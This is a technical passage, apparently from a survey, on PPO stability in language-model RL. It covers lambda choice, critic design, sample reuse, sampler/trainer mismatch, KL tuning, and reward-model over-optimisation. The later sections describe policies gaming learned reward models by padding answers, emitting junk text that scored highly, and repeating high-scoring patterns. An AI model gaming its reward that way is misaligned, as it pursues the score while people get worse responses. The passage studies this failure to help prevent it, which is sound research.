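Value pretraining has since become a familiar part of PPO for reasoning, and *Start Classifying* (2026) lists it among the refinements in recent systems. That paper also trains the critic with classification instead of the usual regression, while *TPPO* (2026) describes a critic that predicts an initial value and then successive changes to it. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists critic accuracy and the choice of $\lambda$ among the open problems.

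### When λ = 1 makes training unstable

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about $\lambda$ in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on as few as four or eight mathematics problems. They report that $\lambda = 1$ made training slower, less efficient or unstable, and call a value below 1 "critical for robustness".

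The two results are compatible, because Fatemi and colleagues used a single $\lambda$ for both networks and so did not test a critic trained at 1.0 with a policy trained at 0.95. The two groups agree about the policy's $\lambda$. In the table above, raising it from 0.99 to 1.0 while keeping the critic's $\lambda$ at 1.0 lowered accuracy from 41.9 to 29.4.

Fatemi and colleagues support their advice with a theorem about the average advantage over a response of $T$ tokens. Let $\delta_T$ be the surprise at the last token and $e$ the largest change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. For long responses, the average advantage is

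$$\frac{\delta_T}{T(1-\lambda)} \pm \frac{e}{1-\lambda} \quad (\lambda < 1), \qquad\qquad \delta_T \pm \frac{eT}{2} \quad (\lambda = 1)$$

where the second term in each case is a bound on the critic's contribution. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the bound is 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 5 at $\lambda = 1$, which looks like a strong case against $\lambda = 1$. But the part that comes from the reward also shrinks when $\lambda$ is below 1, here by a factor of 500. Relative to a final surprise of 1, the bound is 10 times the reward's part at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 5 times at $\lambda = 1$. Where the code rescales advantages, this ratio matters more than the absolute size. The theorem therefore does not explain the instability by itself. A simpler explanation is the extra noise in the advantages at $\lambda = 1$.

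They also object to $\lambda = 1$ for the critic because they say its targets drift upwards after negative rewards and downwards after positive ones. This should not happen under the target formula given earlier, since the predictions cancel and leave only the reward. Their critic differed from ByteDance's in ways that might matter. Its predictions started near zero, and a penalty for moving away from its previous version kept them between zero and the true reward.

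Setting $\lambda = 1$ does not always ruin the policy either. According to *VAPO*, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project used PPO with full observed rewards in place of GAE and performed about as well as methods without a critic. The evidence suggests that $\lambda = 1$ is a good default for the critic when responses are long, but that the best value for the policy depends on how much noise the batch can average out.

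Responses can also become shorter without a critic failure, as the work on concise reasoning shows. After PPO on eight problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 81.0 per cent. On multiple-choice science questions, its responses also became much shorter, but accuracy rose from 40.6 to 53.1 per cent. In the ByteDance failure, by contrast, accuracy collapsed along with length.

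### Spreading a preference reward over the response

Another approach gives tokens a more local signal, so that training depends less on carrying one final score back through the whole response. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a preference reward first among the sentences of a response and then among the tokens of each sentence. To estimate how much a sentence matters, the method replaces it with alternatives and records how the reward model's score changes. A rule from bargaining theory turns these estimates into shares that add up to the original score, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In the PPO code, the token shares scale the advantage of the whole response within fixed limits.

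Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with three seeds per method. They measured how much the PPO objective changed between successive logged steps:

| Measurement | Standard PPO | S2T-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | 0.01134 ± 0.03368 | 0.00101 ± 0.01299 |
| Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | 0.01106 ± 0.02562 | 0.00719 ± 0.01361 |
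| Variance of reward scores, steps 5,000–6,000 | 0.2413 ± 0.3319 | 0.4549 ± 0.4239 |
| KL from the reference model, steps 5,000–6,000 | 0.00523 ± 0.00139 | 0.00837 ± 0.00289 |

The average change fell by about 90 per cent early in training and by a third later on. But the reported spreads are larger than the averages, so three seeds provide weak evidence for the size of the effect. A smoother objective also does not necessarily mean a steadier preference reward, and late in training the reward scores varied more under the new method. A reward model larger than the one used for training scored the new method's responses above those of standard PPO in 51.1 per cent of comparisons and below them in 39.5 per cent, so the smoother objective did not lower the preference score.

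Dividing the reward more finely does not always make training safer. In one run at a high learning rate, two methods that assign credit directly to tokens saw their training reward fall below zero and stay there for much of the run, while KL kept growing. S2T-RLHF avoided this. Chen and colleagues argue that a preference score is too noisy to judge single tokens precisely, and that sentences are a better unit. S2T-RLHF took 81.5 per cent more time per step, mostly to score the altered sentences. It also cannot correct a reward model that scores the wrong responses higher, because it only redistributes the score.

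### One prediction or several

When there are several rewards, the critic usually predicts their weighted sum, so its correct prediction changes whenever the weights do. In the earlier mathematics example, the average task reward was 0.5 and the average preference reward was 1.0. With a task weight of 1 and a preference weight of 0.5, the critic should predict 1.0 on average, excluding the KL penalty. If the developer raises the preference weight to 1, the correct average prediction becomes 1.5, even though the policy has not changed.

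Until the critic's predictions rise to match the rewards, responses seem better than expected. At $\lambda = 0.95$, most of this error cancels between neighbouring tokens because their predictions are too low by about the same amount. The error does not cancel at the end of the response, where no further prediction follows. The final token's advantage is 0.5 too high and that of a token 20 positions earlier is about 0.18 too high, so the update reinforces whatever ending the policy wrote. Rescaling the advantages removes only part of the error, which is larger for prompts with high preference scores.

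A critic with one output per reward avoids the sudden change. Its predictions of 0.5 and 1.0 remain correct, and the code can recombine them with the new weights. It can equally compute an advantage $\hat A_{t,i}$ for each reward and add them up:

$$\hat A_t = w_1 \hat A_{t,1} + \dots + w_n \hat A_{t,n}$$

with the KL charge as a further term. Because GAE is linear, this equals the advantage from a single critic if all predictions are exact and both designs use the same $\lambda$. Separate outputs therefore help only with learning the predictions and with changes of weight. They are most relevant to schemes that adjust the weights during a run, and Safe RLHF goes further by training separate critics for reward and cost.

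Separate outputs may also help when the weights stay fixed. Liang and colleagues trained an image model with PPO on three equally weighted rewards, and compared a critic with one output per reward to a critic with a single shared output:

| Reward | Before training | Shared output | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between image and text | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| Predicted human preference | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.344 |
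| Correct objects and arrangement | 0.156 | 0.424 | 0.499 |

All three rewards ended higher when the critic had a separate output for each. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the different scales of the rewards, which a single output has to fit together. The comparison isolates the design of the critic well, but it used an image model, which builds its output through repeated denoising, so it is uncertain how far the gain carries over to text.

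Results from video games are less encouraging. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested multi-objective PPO in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. In this method, the critic has one output per reward, and both the policy and the critic receive the reward weights as inputs. They trained it on many weightings so that a user could later choose one without retraining. They trained 30 agents per method on each of three games and evaluated the best. Ordinary PPO, which cannot respond to the weights, often reached higher returns than multi-objective PPO.

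The multi-objective agent also responded unevenly to the weights. In Tetris, the rank correlation between a reward's weight and how much of that reward the agent earned was between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three rewards. In Snake, it was 0.96 for one reward but −0.66 for another, so the agent tended to earn less of that second reward when its weight was higher. The experiment changed the critic, the inputs and the range of weights together, so the lower returns can't be attributed specifically to using separate outputs. But the correlations show that a policy may not respond to the weights as intended, even when the critic can recombine its predictions for any weights.

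## Policy updates that are too large, and the KL penalty

An advantage applies to the policy that generated the response. If an update changes that policy a lot, a token that used to lead to good answers may no longer do so, and the reward can fall even though every advantage was accurate when it was computed. This can happen even with a good critic, and also in GRPO. The size of the change depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch.

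### Reusing the same samples

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested how many times a run can safely reuse each batch. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, with no KL penalty and a clipping range of 0.2, and made 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch. They repeated the runs with a quadratic penalty in place of clipping. The table shows the percentage of problems that the instruction-tuned models solved on MATH500, a standard test.

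| Model size | Objective | Before training | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Clipping | 52.8 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 billion | Quadratic penalty | 52.8 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3 billion | Clipping | 64.5 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 billion | Quadratic penalty | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| 7 billion | Clipping | 75.6 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 |
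| 7 billion | Quadratic penalty | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

With clipping, four passes did little harm. With eight, the two smaller models lost about 30 per cent of their accuracy, and with 16, all three models solved 10 per cent of the problems or fewer. Each setting had only one run, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain a collapse at all three sizes.

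Splitting a fresh batch into smaller parts and taking a gradient step on each also makes the data stale, but this did less harm than repeated passes over the same batch. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, training collapsed with eight passes over an unsplit batch, but not with one pass over a batch split into eight parts. Four passes were safe without splitting but could cause a collapse when the batch was also split.

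The quadratic penalty shows what clipping lacks. Its objective for one token is

$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient with respect to the ratio is $1 - 5(\rho_t - 1)$. It is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0 at 1.2, and −1 at 1.4, where it pushes the ratio back down. With clipping, the gradient at 1.4 is 0, so the token's own term does not push the ratio back.

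The penalty also halves the gradient at a ratio of 1.1, where clipping has no effect, so its updates are generally smaller. Çağatan and colleagues used the same learning rate for both objectives, so their comparison does not show how much of the stability came from the smaller updates and how much from the push back. When they started from the 7-billion-parameter base model and made 16 passes, accuracy with the penalty still fell from 55.3 per cent before training to 20.6 per cent. With clipping, it fell to 0.2 per cent.

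The share of tokens outside the clipping range is a better early warning of too much sample reuse than the KL divergence between successive policies. In the clipped runs, that share rose sharply before training became unstable, while the KL divergence was about the same size under both objectives.

With a learned preference reward, aggressive updates harmed the model without causing a collapse. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt and, like GRPO, has no critic. With clipping, the reward rose quickly while the responses grew longer. The model's score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 59.6 to 47.0, compared with 55.6 under the quadratic penalty. The clipped and quadratic versions won similar shares of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 (18.2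 and 17.1 per cent), but after a correction for length the clipped version won 7.3 per cent and the quadratic version 11.3 per cent.

### Learning rate and entropy

A high learning rate has much the same effect as extra passes, because each step moves the policy further. The InstructGPT paper tested rates between 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on models of 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. Every PPO run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ without pretraining text mixed into the updates diverged, and runs with such text were less sensitive to the learning rate. The safe rate also depends on model size, so *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) searched for a rate separately at each size, then lowered it steadily during training.

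Large updates can also use up the policy's entropy, partly because of clipping. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token at a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. An unusual token that led to a better answer therefore gains little from one batch, while common tokens quickly become dominant. This is the usual argument for a higher upper limit, such as the 1.28 in VAPO. Çağatan and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster with clipping than with the quadratic penalty, even with a single pass over the data.

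A simple way to keep entropy up is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models with GRPO, taking one gradient step per batch for stability. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, higher temperatures gave better accuracy but less stable entropy, which could grow out of control.

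### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this mismatch from the change that an update makes. PPO's clipping addresses the ratio between the new and old policy, but not the ratio between the two programs' probabilities at the same weights. Even with one gradient step per batch, the model therefore trains on responses sampled from a slightly different policy.

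The difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities is small on average but can be large for single tokens. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the largest gap in a batch was often close to 1 in log probability, a factor of about 2.7. To isolate the effect, the researchers built VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compared it with the widely used sampler vLLM. They first used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that has no clipping and takes one step per batch. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run improved until about step 280, then its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the validation reward reached 0.534.

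GRPO runs failed too. The clipped objective needs each token's probability under the old policy, and the software can either keep the sampler's value or have the trainer recompute it. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 0.25. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the ratio of new to old probability starts at 1 and doesn't show the mismatch. If the software keeps the sampler's value, the ratio starts at 1.25, which is outside the clipping range before any update.

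Neither choice kept a 1.7-billion-parameter model stable. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse further. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93. Runs with two more random seeds and with a Llama model led to the same conclusion.

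The usual monitoring can also miss the mismatch. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the estimated KL divergence between the updated and old policies stayed close to that of the healthy run for 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. That estimate uses the trainer's probabilities for both policies, so it leaves out the sampler. Logging the gap between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities for the same tokens is a more direct check. Another is to test whether updates have the intended effect. In a short test that kept the sampler's probabilities, 17.3 per cent of tokens had their probability move in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

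This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run, because only the sampler differed. But the experiments used mathematics problems and optimisers without a critic, so they do not show how often mismatch causes failures in PPO runs with a preference reward. PPO has no built-in protection from mismatch, because the two programs produce different results before the choice of optimiser matters.

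Exact samplers are slower than ordinary ones, so developers also correct for the mismatch afterwards. The most successful correction in these tests multiplied each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, up to a cap, and discarded responses whose total mismatch was too large. With this correction, training closely followed the VeXact run. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites an argument that much of the mismatch comes from BF16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits, and that using FP16 for both the trainer and the sampler greatly reduces it.

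*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead halves the learning rate at fixed intervals, arguing that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. If so, a lower learning rate can stabilize a run whose underlying problem is numerical, and the improvement does not prove that the original rate was too high for other reasons.

### The collapse experiments behind PPO-max

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the best-known study of instability in PPO with a preference reward, predates the mismatch research. Zheng, Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. With standard PPO, the preference reward kept rising and the training loss stabilized, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses to be correspondingly better. The policy had started repeating fixed patterns that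 earned high scores.

The collapse was visible in the longer responses, the growing KL divergence from the reference model, and the falling perplexity, but never in the reward or the loss. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the policy, so a low value means that the policy assigns high probability to the tokens it writes. The distribution of scores kept the same shape while training was stable, then developed a long tail after the collapse.

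Zheng and colleagues tried many known adjustments and combined the ones they judged most effective into PPO-max:

| Part of PPO-max | What it does | What the experiments showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalisation and clipping | Rescales scores by their past mean and spread, and caps extreme values | More stable than standard PPO, but a tight cap only delayed the problem |
| KL penalty | Charges each token for drift from the reference model | Lasting stability at a weight of 0.05 |
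| Critic pretraining | Trains the critic before the policy | A steadier start |
| Clipped critic loss | Limits changes in the critic's predictions | Conflicted with changes to the advantages in some combinations |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall size of each gradient | Little visible difference between caps |
| Small sample buffer | Keeps training data close to the current policy | Very stale data caused fluctuations late in training |
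| Pretraining loss | Adds ordinary text to the updates | Reduced the loss of knowledge on a Chinese exam |

Zheng and colleagues also tested several adjustments that they left out. Dividing rewards by their running spread, without centring or capping them, did not prevent the collapse. Changing PPO's clipping range made little difference. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens, could stabilise training, but only with a carefully chosen cap, and changing that cap by 10 per cent made the run fail. They recommended a KL penalty instead because it worked as well and was easier to set.

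PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmful topics, human judges preferred its responses in 62 per cent of comparisons and the starting model's in 5 per cent. For helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent. These results support the combination of techniques as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about its individual parts, because most of the tests added techniques to standard PPO instead of removing them one at a time from the finished recipe.

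Some of the findings may also be specific to ordinary dialogue. Results here were similar whether the critic was copied from the reward model or from the fine-tuned language model, but in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a copied critic ruined training on long mathematical solutions. Both groups still found that pretraining the critic helped.

### Normalising and clipping a single reward

The first row of the table involves a simple calculation. The code subtracts the mean score $m$, divides by the standard deviation $s$, and limits the result to a range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$:

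$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r - m}{s},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

If scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, normalization turns a score of 6 into 1 and an outlying score of 30 into 7, which clipping at $\delta = 3$ reduces to 3. Clipping stops one extreme score from dominating an update, but it also removes any difference between responses beyond the cap. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, looser caps allowed higher rewards, but higher rewards did not mean that people liked the responses better. With a cap of 0.3, training looked stable for a while, but the warning curves kept rising.

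In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) used PPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise Icelandic supreme court rulings, with a reward model built from pairs of preferred and rejected summaries. In the first runs, the policy soon produced empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings. The reward model gave this text inflated scores, and KL rose sharply. After they normalised the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training, without clipping, training became much more stable.

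Normalisation does not correct the reward model, which may still prefer junk to a summary. It works partly by changing the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Leaving out the cap, the penalised reward is

$$\frac{r - m}{s} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{s}\big(r - m - s\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

Subtracting $m$ lowers every response's total by the same amount, which the critic can learn to predict. Dividing by $s$ changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. With a standard deviation of 4, a $\beta$ of 0.05 on the normalised scores is equivalent to 0.2 on the original scores. If the Icelandic reward model's scores varied widely, the KL penalty in the first runs was very weak in practice, and normalising strengthened it.

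That would also fit the slow learning that followed. The trained model scored 0.269 on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, slightly below the 0.283 before PPO. A legal expert who ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings gave the PPO version an average rank of 2.20, compared with 2.36 for the version before PPO. The difference is too small, and the rulings too few, to show an improvement. Normalisation made the run safer, but there is only weak evidence that the run was worthwhile.

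It also matters whether $m$ and $s$ stay fixed. Harðarson and colleagues set them at the start, whereas PPO-max updates them from past scores. Suppose the policy's responses become more alike and $s$ shrinks from 4 to 1. The same difference in raw score between two responses then counts four times as much relative to the KL penalty, even though $\beta$ is unchanged. With several rewards, normalising each one separately also changes their relative weights.

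### Choosing β

Even a run with only one reward model has two terms to balance, so $\beta$ is the first reward weight to tune. If training could reach the exact optimum for a given $\beta$, the policy's probability for a response $y$ would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy would choose the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 485 million times as often at $\beta = 0.05$. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows why any error in the reward model is so dangerous when $\beta$ is small.

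The InstructGPT experiments are the usual historical reference for setting the KL coefficient $\beta$. In human ratings of PPO models trained with different values of $\beta$, both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* had earlier used 0.02 for most runs, a value chosen less formally to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable.

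Other experiments favoured higher values. *SuperHF* (2023) reports a sweep for a PPO baseline in which only $\beta$ changed:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the end | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.21 | −2.13 |

The reward was lowest without a KL penalty, because training became unstable. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to raise the preference reward may therefore reduce it. Each figure averages 400 responses from a single run, so the peak at 0.2 is less certain than the contrast between very small and moderate values. In *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023), 0.3 was the best $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1.0, and near 1.0 the model performed almost the same as before reinforcement learning.

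The difference between 0.02 and 0.3 is not surprising, since the reward models, response lengths and tasks all differed. Copying $\beta$ from another project is therefore unreliable unless the reward scale matches too. Zheng and colleagues found their weight of 0.05 critical to stability, although Anthropic had reported little effect from a weight of 0.001. In the sweep by Zheng and colleagues, looser penalties led to higher rewards but also to more drift.

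A larger $\beta$ cannot prevent every kind of damage either. PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard language tests, and raising $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times the default, left some of the losses in place and considerably reduced the validation reward. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better.

### Adjusting β automatically

A fixed $\beta$ does not produce a fixed amount of drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that PPO runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore set a target for the KL and let the code adjust $\beta$:

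$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 8, the measured KL is 12 and $\beta$ is 0.05. The relative error is $(12 - 8)/8 = 0.5$, which the clip function reduces to 0.2. The new $\beta$ is $0.05 \times 1.02 = 0.051$. A KL of 80 would give the same $\beta$, because clipping limits each change in $\beta$ to 2 per cent.

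The cap keeps a noisy KL measurement from changing the penalty sharply, but it also makes the controller slow. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. A policy can collapse within 50 updates, and in that time $\beta$ can grow by a factor of at most 2.7. If $\beta$ starts ten times too small, the controller needs at least 117 updates to correct it.

The same formula can cause swings in the KL. While the KL is above its target, $\beta$ keeps rising, even if the policy has already begun to move back towards the reference model. $\beta$ therefore peaks just as the KL returns to 8. The penalty is then too strong and can push the KL below the target, after which $\beta$ slowly falls and the policy may drift away again. The preference reward can follow the same cycle, falling as the policy moves back towards the reference model and rising as it drifts away. The size of these swings depends on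 how quickly the policy responds to a change in $\beta$.

A change in $\beta$ alone can move the penalised total. If the KL stays at 8 while $\beta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the total drops by 0.4 with no change in the policy. The critic's predictions also become outdated, because they include the KL penalty. Plotting $\beta$ alongside the reward curves helps anyone using a controller spot this. If a swing in the total follows $\beta$, the remedy is a controller that changes $\beta$ more slowly, or a fixed $\beta$, rather than a new reward model.

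### How the reward model affects the choice

The right strength of the KL penalty depends on how reliable the reward model is. In PPO experiments, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that overall performance dropped sharply as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance was less sensitive to $\beta$, and at a smaller $\beta$ the policy performed better than the one trained with the 13-billion-parameter model. A stronger reward model stays accurate over a wider range of responses, so the policy can move further before higher scores stop corresponding to better responses.

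The choice of test can hide the harm from too weak a penalty. On AlpacaEval 2, the smallest $\beta$ gave the best score, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 as the judge, and the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the judge and the reward models gave high scores to similar responses. Selecting $\beta$ by such a test would favour too weak a penalty.

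More recently, the preference training in Nemotron-Cascade used GRPO with one gradient step per batch. When training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model collapsed early, Wang and colleagues relied on three techniques. They added a KL term to the loss, and they bounded the rewards by normalising them within each group and applying the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. They also switched from a token-level loss to a sequence-level loss, which helped to stop the responses from growing. If one response has 100 tokens and another 900, a token-level loss gives the longer one 90 per cent of the weight, whereas a sequence-level loss gives each response half.

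The table shows the best checkpoint before any collapse. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests, and a language model judges the answers. Style control corrects for features such as length.

| Reward model | Techniques | Step | ArenaHard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | KL term, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 7 billion | KL term, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
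| 7 billion | KL term, sequence-level loss, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| 72 billion | KL term, sequence-level loss, bounded rewards | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| 72 billion | Token-level loss only | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

With the smaller reward model, training lasted almost three times as long when all the techniques were used. The gain in quality is less clear, because bounding the rewards raised the ordinary score but slightly lowered the style-controlled score. With the larger reward model, results were equal or slightly better without any of the three techniques.

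All the runs with the smaller reward model used the same KL weight, 0.001, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term. That weight isn't comparable with a PPO setting such as 0.02, because GRPO applies it in the loss, alongside rescaled advantages. The runs with the smaller and larger reward models also trained different policies, which explains much of the gap in their scores.

A separate comparison gives better evidence about the reward model because it kept the policy and the training recipe the same. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter one, response length was much more stable, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems ended about 3 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should add the stabilising techniques only when a run shows signs of trouble.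 The KL penalty is still the first thing to try for a developer who cannot afford a larger reward model.

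## Over-optimising a learned preference reward

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that an earlier policy wrote. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model scores responses that are less and less like its training data. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons, the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The policy learns to write longer answers, which people like at first. Once the answers are longer than people want, the preference reward keeps rising even though people like the responses less.

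Random error in the scores cannot by itself explain such a fall in quality. Suppose a score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of score then reflects, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of error, so quality rises more slowly than the score but still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens.

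Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed how little the training data determine the scores of new responses. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was less than one percentage point. They then trained policies with PPO and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the policies' responses. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

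### Why held-out prompts do not reveal it

Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted policy scores well on its training prompts but worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can earn high scores from the reward model on both, because a habit such as padding answers raises the score on any prompt.

Scoring the policy with a reward model that wasn't used to train it can reveal over-optimisation. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one for reinforcement learning. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the score from the model used for training no longer carried over to the score from the other model.

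That test probably understates the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the two reward models were built from language models with the same pretraining data, which makes their errors more alike. In their experiments, they used one reward model to choose the best of several responses and others to score the chosen response. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the first gave higher scores than reward models with different seeds.

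### The law of Gao and colleagues

Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained a policy with PPO to raise a proxy's score, with no KL penalty in most runs, and scored the same responses with the gold model for comparison.

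The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Its gain over the starting policy fitted the formula

$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the formula gives:

| KL | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
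|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 55 | 7.4 | about 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The peak is where the slope $a - b - b \ln d$ equals zero. Here that means $\ln d = 1$, so $d$ is about 2.72 and the KL is about 7.4. The gain falls to zero when $\ln d = a/b = 2$, at a KL of about 55. Beyond that point, the policy gets a lower score from the gold model than the model it started from.

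Small changes in $b$ move the peak substantially. If $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL of 7.4 to about 20, and the largest gain grows from 1.36 to 1.79. In the PPO experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so the policy could train for longer before its gold reward fell. This fits with Nemotron-Cascade, which got better results with a larger reward model.

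Adding a KL penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would have, but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The formula describes the shape of the curve better than it predicts where a particular run will peak. A developer cannot estimate $a$ and $b$ without a gold score, which an ordinary run lacks. The formula also fails near a KL of 0, where its slope is infinite. The gold model is itself a learned reward model, and it always labelled the higher-scoring response as better. People are inconsistent and sometimes choose a response that only looks good, so the experiments cannot measure over-optimisation caused by these mistakes.

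### Later tests of the law

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a different model family. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model as the proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model as the gold model, and trained for 15 epochs.

The original experiments found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they argue, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

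$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

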